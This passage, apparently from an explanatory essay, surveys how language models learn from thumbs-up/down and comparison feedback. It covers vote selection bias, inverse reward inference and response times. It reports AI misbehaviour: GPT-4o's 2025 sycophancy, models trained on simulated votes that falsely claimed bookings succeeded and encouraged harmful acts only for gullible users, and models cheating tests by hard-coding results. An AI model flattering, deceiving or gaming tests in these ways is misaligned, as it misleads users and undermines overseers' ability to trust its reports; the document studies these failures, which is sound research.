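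To train a model on one user's style, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, counted that user's texts as approved and other users' texts as disapproved. With these labels, ordinary BCO also penalises whatever good writers have in common, because a "no" doesn't distinguish the wrong style from bad writing. To correct for this, Ma, Zhao and colleagues subtract an estimate of the overlap, which they have to supply as an extra number.

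Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one case, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO. But most of their labels came from comparisons, with the winner counted as desirable and the loser as undesirable, even if both answers were good or both were bad. Jung and colleagues made their thumbs-up data from helpfulness scores, counting only the top score as approval. These results are good evidence that the training works, but weaker evidence about what models would learn from real votes.

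### Who votes, and who doesn't

Real votes are rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers voted on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues also had a language model judge the tone of each developer's next message, and it found negative reactions on about 7% of turns and positive ones on about 1%. Most displeasure therefore never reached the buttons. (A developer can also be annoyed by a correct answer, as they point out.)

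People respond much more often in an organised trial. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations.

Low turnout matters more because people tend to vote when an answer delights or annoys them, so voters are not a random sample of users. Suppose 1,000 answers on some topic receive 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. All three rows of this table fit those votes exactly.

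| Answers that satisfied the user | Satisfied users who vote | Dissatisfied users who vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3.75% |
| 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 15% |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) explains that each topic has only two counts, which can't determine three unknowns. More votes from the same users would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't rule out any row. In the paper's simulation, 62% of answers were satisfactory, but dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to vote as satisfied users, so only 26% of the votes were positive.

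Their best method assumes that about 7% of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users vote about two and a half times as often. It estimated the quality at 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. Morandi and Viswanathan believe that any company can get these turnout figures from its feedback records. This seems wrong, because the records show only votes per answer, which are 2% and 3% in every row of the table. False assumptions can also make the method less accurate than the raw approval rate. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to vote than satisfied ones, the method was off by 12.5 percentage points and the raw rate by 2.5.

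Missing votes can also change what a model learns. For example, a flattering answer might delight 100 of its 1,000 readers and slightly annoy the other 900. If 20 of the delighted readers vote for it and only nine of the annoyed readers vote against it, the answer gets 69% approval although 90% of its readers disliked it. Counting silence as disapproval would not be a safe correction, because satisfied users often leave no feedback either, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out.

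Training methods can cope with very unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels. KTO still beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) got comparable results from balanced labels and from one desirable answer for every hundred undesirable ones. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded examples at random, whereas the responses that users leave unrated are not a random sample.

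BCO corrects for differences in the mix of prompts behind thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Suppose writing prompts receive 90 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, while coding prompts receive 10 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down. A model might learn to treat coding as bad. BCO multiplies the weight of each thumbs-down by 9 for writing prompts and by 1/9 for coding prompts, so the disapproved answers have the same mix of prompts as the approved ones. This makes the two groups of voters comparable, but it doesn't correct for differences between voters and people who didn't vote.

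### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case of thumbs data in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

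OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to make better use of memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the votes probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

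Before release, the results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users and later called this the wrong decision.

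The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs votes as one of their measures, along with side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If training on votes makes a model more flattering because flattery wins votes, the model will score higher on a test that counts votes. The expert testers were useful partly because they judged by a different standard.

This case is weak evidence about the effect of the votes alone. OpenAI made several changes together, and neither of its reports describes a version of the model trained with the other changes but without the votes, which could show whether the votes were necessary for the problem. It is also unclear how new the use of votes was. OpenAI's shorter first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, whereas the second presents the reward signal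 as an addition. Willison, in a comment also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, after collecting it for years.

The case shows that a model can get good ratings from users and still break its developer's rules. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer may accurately record what the user enjoyed, but it is a wrong label if the target rule is the one in the guidelines.

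OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try models early. In its first report, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help with answers people later regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

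### A controlled version with simulated users

Experiments can separate the effect of votes from other changes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, with repeated rounds of KTO on votes from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, so these raters, too, saw only part of what happened. They tended to give negative feedback when the assistant admitted the error, and it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use. These habits appeared within a few rounds, and Gemma-2 models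 developed similar ones.

Williams and colleagues then tested a therapy-like setting in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A model that tells the groups apart can win approval from both, whereas one that treats all users alike would lose the approval of one group.

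Such a model is hard to catch. A test with 100 random users would have a 13% chance of including no gameable user. The model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the questions lacked the cues it responded to. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, though it improved the test scores. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant then steered users away from booking.

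The researchers designed these users and scenarios so that harmful answers would earn approval, so the results don't show how often this happens with real people. The descriptions of gameable users also contained hints that they were gullible, although Williams and colleagues report that the effect doesn't depend on these hints. But the cause is much clearer within the simulation than in OpenAI's case, because the model behaved differently towards two groups whose main difference was how they voted.

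### Reading the rule back out of the ratings

If a company can't be sure what its ratings reward, it might try to extract the rule from them. Most research on this uses comparisons instead of single votes. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce people's choices. Their method has five steps:

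1. Show a language model each pair of answers with the person's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it.
2. Group similar principles together.
3. Keep one from each group.
4. Ask a language model which answer each principle would favour in every pair.
5. Keep the principles that agree most often with the people.

They tested such lists on 65 comparisons that the method hadn't seen. GPT-4o predicted people's real choices about as well without a list as with one, because it already tended to agree with people. Its success on those choices is therefore little evidence about the list. Reversing every choice made the test more informative: GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one.

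Some of the principles also described doubtful preferences. Across three datasets, people chose the answer with a numbered list 62% to 73% of the time when that principle applied. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, chose "overly lengthy" answers 57% of the time. They usually rejected answers that put neutrality before information, but such answers won 58% of the time in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics.

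Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, convert the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and train a small network to describe the difference using about four of 32 features. A language model then puts each feature into words, but it isn't asked to guess people's reasons. Finally, a statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, allowing for length.

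| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena's later name) | headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | informal language or slang | +7 |

Agreeableness had no consistent effect either. Critical answers that stressed harms did better on Reddit and worse in Community Alignment, a dataset about people's values. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that raters favoured politeness in other datasets but apparently not in general Chatbot Arena data. A company that pools such datasets is therefore training its model on judgements that follow different rules.

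The features predict choices moderately well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that people can't interpret. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so we can learn little from the results about how much raters value accuracy.

A list of principles can predict raters' choices well and still not be the right one. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists may explain the same choices equally well, and that none can establish what the raters were thinking. For one group of PRISM raters, their method produced different lists from the same 80 comparisons. Movva and colleagues found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as the earlier method, including the dislike of refusals, which the earlier method had missed.

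Some evidence connects the features to people's reasons. Raters in Community Alignment sometimes explained why they chose an answer, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair of answers. But 33% matched when Movva and colleagues substituted random inactive features, so many of the matches may be coincidental.

It is easier to show that a feature affects a model trained on the ratings. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the changed data scored 46% on a safety test, compared with 9% for one trained on the original data, and did about as well on other tests. Training on the original labels had evidently led the model to score unsafe answers higher, regardless of whether the voters wanted such content, disliked being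 lectured or were just seeing what the chatbots would do.

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Most of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably does not explain this. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. "Penalise sustainability" and "penalise irrelevant material" could therefore both fit these choices, but only the first rule would penalise a good answer to someone who asks how to cut their household's emissions.

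## What can be added to yes/no answers

A company that can't tell whether its raters penalise sustainability or irrelevant material could show them a good answer to a question about cutting a household's emissions, where sustainability is relevant. That one case would separate the two rules better than thousands more like those already in the dataset. The company can also collect other evidence, such as how long raters take to answer, how they decide doubtful cases and what reasons they give. Each type of evidence removes some ambiguities, leaves others and depends on its own assumptions.

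### Questions on which the candidate rules disagree

A learner that chooses its own questions can calculate in advance how much each one is likely to reveal. For example, four rules that fit 2, 4, 6 in Wason's task are: consecutive even numbers, increasing by two, increasing in equal steps, and increasing. If the learner considers only these rules and thinks them equally likely, its uncertainty is 2 bits. If it asks about 3, 10, 17, two of the rules give "yes" and two give "no", so either answer would leave two rules and reduce the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.

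If it asks about 1, 4, 9 instead, only one rule gives "yes". There is a 25% chance of a "yes", which would settle the matter, and a 75% chance of a "no", which would leave three rules, or 1.58 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81. In general,

expected gain = H(rule) − average of H(rule | answer)

where H is the uncertainty in bits. The last column of the table is for a judge who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

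| Question | Rules that give "yes" | Gain, reliable judge | Gain, unreliable judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 3, 10, 17 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1 of 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

A question's expected gain is calculated only over the rules the learner is considering. Once the shop's learner had a single "and" rule left, every further question had an expected gain of zero, including the one about 000 that would have exposed its mistake.

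A learner can also start out confident about the wrong things. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied this in robots that first learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it passes to a person. The robot may then draw the wrong conclusion about distance to people, and with the standard method it uses its first few questions to correct it.

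Merker and colleagues adjust the robot's beliefs before it asks any questions. The robot keeps what it learned about features the demonstrations covered well, resets its beliefs about features the teacher neglected, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, hardly matter. It then shows the person pairs of movements with the highest expected gain, which now tend to differ in the neglected features. In simulations of two tasks with 20 combinations of neglected features, this method scored 13.0% higher than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage for any combination was 30.8%, after four questions.

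In a study with 12 people, the robot also learned more when it told them which feature it was unsure about, and this helped most when combined with the adjusted beliefs. The experimenters specified which features were neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find them itself. Directing people's attention can also lower the robot's score. In simulations with one neglected feature, the score rose at first and then fell, because answers about a single feature gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

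The participants judged simulated movements because a real robot would have needed a safety filter, leaving them only acceptable behaviour to judge. Merker and colleagues cite evidence that reward models calibrated on acceptable behaviour alone score unacceptable behaviour too highly. A company that shows raters only polished answers may have the same problem.

### Behaviour in several environments

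When a learner infers rewards from behaviour, changing the environment has the same effect as asking a new question. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. This could be because only x is rewarding, or because a second square, y, is rewarding too, but less so. The experimenter can then move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four. If the agent now goes to y, x cannot be the only rewarding square.

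Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can create any environment with the same states can measure the reward of every state as precisely as desired, apart from the choice of units and zero point. The method has three steps:

1. Make the agent choose between pairs of states, and keep pairing the winners until the best state is left.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For each other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

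The third step settles the earlier question of whether outcomes A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. An agent that prefers B to an even chance of A or C must value them at 0, 9 and 10. Each choice halves the range in which B's value can lie, so seven choices narrow it to less than 1% of the distance between A and C. One environment can offer such a choice in every state at once, and about 20 environments are enough for 100 states.

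Identifying an agent's goal by observing it in several environments requires that the agent always act optimally and that the experimenter see what it would do from every state. Even then, an agent that values all states equally could behave in any way, including as if it had a goal. Adding environments also can't rule out the reversed planner that Armstrong and Mindermann described, which Amin and Singh exclude by assumption.

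They also simulated a more limited experimenter, who could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After a single maze, the largest error for any square was more than 5, even with the best maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, it was 0.97 if the mazes were random and 0.27 if the experimenter chose each one to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

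*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies this point to systems in which a person works with an agent and can help it learn the goal. If they share only one environment, the ambiguity remains.

### Decisions in doubtful cases

Suppose a rater always knows whether an answer is true and approves only the true ones. These verdicts don't show whether the rater thinks it is worse to approve a false answer or reject a true one, because the rater never risks either mistake. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), show that decisions made under uncertainty reveal how the rater weighs the two mistakes.

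One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the cost of treating someone who isn't, and 1 − c the cost of missing a real one. Treatment has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and doing nothing has an expected cost of q(1 − c), so treatment is better when q is greater than c. A doctor who treats only patients with at least a 20% risk therefore considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

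To locate c within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and 185 decisions locate the threshold within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 1,845. If every case is clear, p is 0 and no number of decisions is enough.

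These figures are for a doctor who uses all the available information correctly. If the doctor ignores some of it and the learner knows which parts, the same formula applies. If the learner has to work out what the doctor ignores, halving the error can take about four times as many decisions, and the method needs a further technical condition.

The learner must also know how likely each outcome was, which is harder with chatbot ratings than with medical records. Suppose a rater approves an answer that has a 60% chance of being true, but believes the chance is 90% because the answer sounds confident. A learner that uses the 60% figure will overestimate the rater's tolerance for errors.

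### Response times

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Experiments have found a similar pattern even in simple judgements, such as which of two numbers is larger. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use this pattern to solve a problem with choice data. If people choose x over y 60% of the time, x may still be worse on average, because the other 40% of choices could come from much stronger preferences, as in the earlier example where 60% of users slightly preferred a short answer and 40% badly needed a detailed one.

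If stronger preferences produce faster answers, the users who need detail will respond first. Let p be the share of choices that go to x, and F_x(t) and F_y(t) the shares of x choices and y choices made by time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y on average if

(1 − p) × F_y(t) ≤ p × F_x(t) at every time t

The condition is that y never leads x in the running vote count. The result needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. In the example, the early votes go to the detailed answer, so the condition fails and the 60% majority doesn't show which answer is better on average. The proof does assume that strength and speed are related in the same way for every choice, so a group of slow readers could mislead the learner.

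Response times can also help predict choices between options that people have never compared. If someone quickly chooses a over z but takes a long time to choose b over z, they probably prefer a to b. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested a precise version of this idea on real choices between gambles. It predicted 76% of new choices correctly in one dataset and 72% in another, while the standard methods managed at most 60% and 59%. An earlier test on choices between snacks reached 81%. The method requires people to make the same choice many times, and its advantage disappeared when the task was to predict how often people would choose each option, which required a stronger assumption about the noise.

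Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, bring response times into reward models. They assume that evidence for each option builds up over time with some randomness, at a rate that depends on the difference in reward r, and that the person answers when the evidence reaches a fixed level. If a choice of the first option counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, then in suitable units

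r = average choice / average response time

Response times should help most when raters are almost always consistent. A logistic rater makes so few mistakes at reward differences of 10 and 11 that it would take roughly 300,000 answers about each pair to tell the two differences apart from choices alone. Under the model, the average response time is about 9% shorter for the larger difference, and about 170 timed answers per pair would make that gap twice its standard error. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found that response times help most when preferences are strong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't adapt to every new kind of rater from binary preference labels alone, and that adding response times makes this possible under a similar model of the rater.

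However, Sawarni and colleagues generated the response times in their experiments from the model itself, so we don't know whether real raters' times would help as much. *ResponseRank* gives some reason for doubt. Its method uses only the order of the times, and compares them only within groups, such as one rater's answers. With simulated times, it matched ordinary training using 61% to 83% as much data. With real times from 227 crowdworkers who compared chatbot answers, it did poorly, possibly because the workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked better, raising the reward model's score on a separate test by 3.0 percentage points. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

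### Reasons and written principles

Raters can also explain their verdicts. Suppose the shop's learner has no inductive bias, and the supervisor rejects 110, a friendly reply that offers no refund to a customer who asked for one. The supervisor adds, "because it doesn't offer a refund." The learner can interpret this explanation in more than one way.

| What the learner concludes | Rules left out of 256 |
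|---|---|
| This reply is unacceptable | 128 |
| This reply is unacceptable, but would be fine with a refund | 64 |
| Every reply without a refund is unacceptable | 16 |

On the second reading, the reason therefore gives as much information as one extra verdict, and on the last reading, as much as three. But if the supervisor's rule is that a reply should offer a refund exactly when the customer asked for one, the last reading eliminates the target rule, because that rule accepts 000 and 010. Anyone who has worked in a shop would avoid this mistake, because they know that most customers' letters aren't about refunds.

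Corrections need interpretation too. If the supervisor changes a refund of 110 to 111, the learner gets a rejected reply and an acceptable one that differ only in the refund. If the supervisor also deletes the greeting, perhaps to save space, the correction doesn't show which change mattered. A rubric avoids some of this confusion because the supervisor judges each criterion, such as accuracy or politeness, separately. This shows which criterion an answer failed, but the learner still has to learn what counts as polite and how to combine the criteria when they conflict.

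A statement of purpose can cover cases that no criterion mentions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that explains why they should act in certain ways. A comparable explanation for the shop might be that customers should get what they ask for. This favours "the reply offers a refund exactly when the customer asked" over the "and" rule. It also applies to a request for a replacement, which the three original features can't describe. It is less helpful when someone asks for a refund two years late, because the shop presumably has other purposes.

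Language models have learned from so much human text that they are well placed to interpret such explanations. But a model can understand a principle without acting on it, like the one that quoted its trading charter and then chose profit. Developers can check for this by testing the model on cases where the intended reading and competing readings give different answers, such as 000.

### The same outputs under different instructions

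Developers can also change what a model learns from a verdict by changing the instructions that come before it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that cheat by hard-coding the results the tests expect. The prompts in one version of the training data only set the task, while those in the other also included an instruction to hard-code the results. When tested without that instruction, the model trained with it solved more tasks correctly and cheated less than the model trained without it.

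The table shows which rules fit the training data in each version.

| Rule | Fits cheating after an ordinary prompt | Fits cheating after a prompt that requests it | Later response to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the prompt asks | no | yes | solves the task |
| Always cheat | yes | yes | cheats |

After an ordinary prompt, approval for cheating is a wrong label and counts as evidence against the intended rule. Adding an instruction to cheat makes the label correct, but it still fits both the intended rule and "always cheat". The method therefore relies on the model's inductive bias to favour following the prompt.

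*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured the effect in two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on arithmetic puzzles that they could pass by tampering with the test. With the added instruction, both models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training. When the researchers removed the instruction, cheating almost disappeared. The models had still learned to cheat, so a user who wrote a similar instruction might bring the behaviour back.

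The wording of the instruction matters: in the *Inoculation Prompting* experiments, four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse than instructions about it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), one prompt asks the model to cheat "because this will help us understand our environments better", while another warns that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat. A model that earns rewards for cheating after the second prompt has evidence for a much worse rule than "exploit weak tests". According to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents doesn't protect it from the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat.

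*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper cites Wong and colleagues, who found that the method gave only partial protection during reinforcement learning, and Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt, regardless of its content. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries a related approach, labelling training examples by how they were evaluated so that the model can learn what stronger oversight would favour. The evidence for this approach so far comes from only two small experiments.

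### Acting on several candidate reward functions

If some ambiguity still remains, a learner doesn't have to pick a single reward function. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, observe that recent research has moved towards learning the whole set of reward functions that fit, though researchers don't agree on how to choose from it. They favour rewards that seldom change over time or that depend on few features, which is a reasonable bias if people's goals are stable and simple.

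In one example, a person moves from A to B, either because they like B or because they dislike A. An assistant planning the person's next trip can choose B without asking why they moved, since B suits both explanations. If B is unavailable and the choice is between A and a third place, the two explanations may favour different destinations, so it becomes worth asking why the person moved.

The value of a question depends on how much better the assistant could act if it knew the answer. In the earlier choice between B and a coin toss between A and C, suppose B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9.

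| Strategy | Result if B is worth 1 | Result if B is worth 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Toss the coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then choose | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Ask someone who is wrong 10% of the time, then choose | 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

A reliable answer is worth 2, so the assistant should ask when the harm of interrupting the user is less than 2. If the same choice will come up 100 times, one answer is worth 200. Always tossing the coin is the cautious option, but it loses 4 whenever B is really worth 9.

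Handing doubtful cases back to a person has a similar drawback. The two serious candidate rules in the shop give different answers only for 000 and 010. If 60% of letters are of these types, a learner that passes them all to the supervisor handles only the other 40%. If it instead asks about one such letter and remembers the answer, it can handle the rest itself.

Agreement among the candidates is reassuring only if one of them is right. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models, which shared some errors. An assistant that asked for help only when the models disagreed would have repeated those errors without asking.

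If a rule accepts only one case in a million, a learner that asks about every case on which the remaining candidate rules disagree will ask far too many questions, because each new case is the one accepted by some remaining candidate. A learner that instead follows the majority of candidates, and finds out afterwards whether it was right, needs no questions and makes at most one mistake. But that mistake is on the case the rule accepts, which may be the one that matters most.
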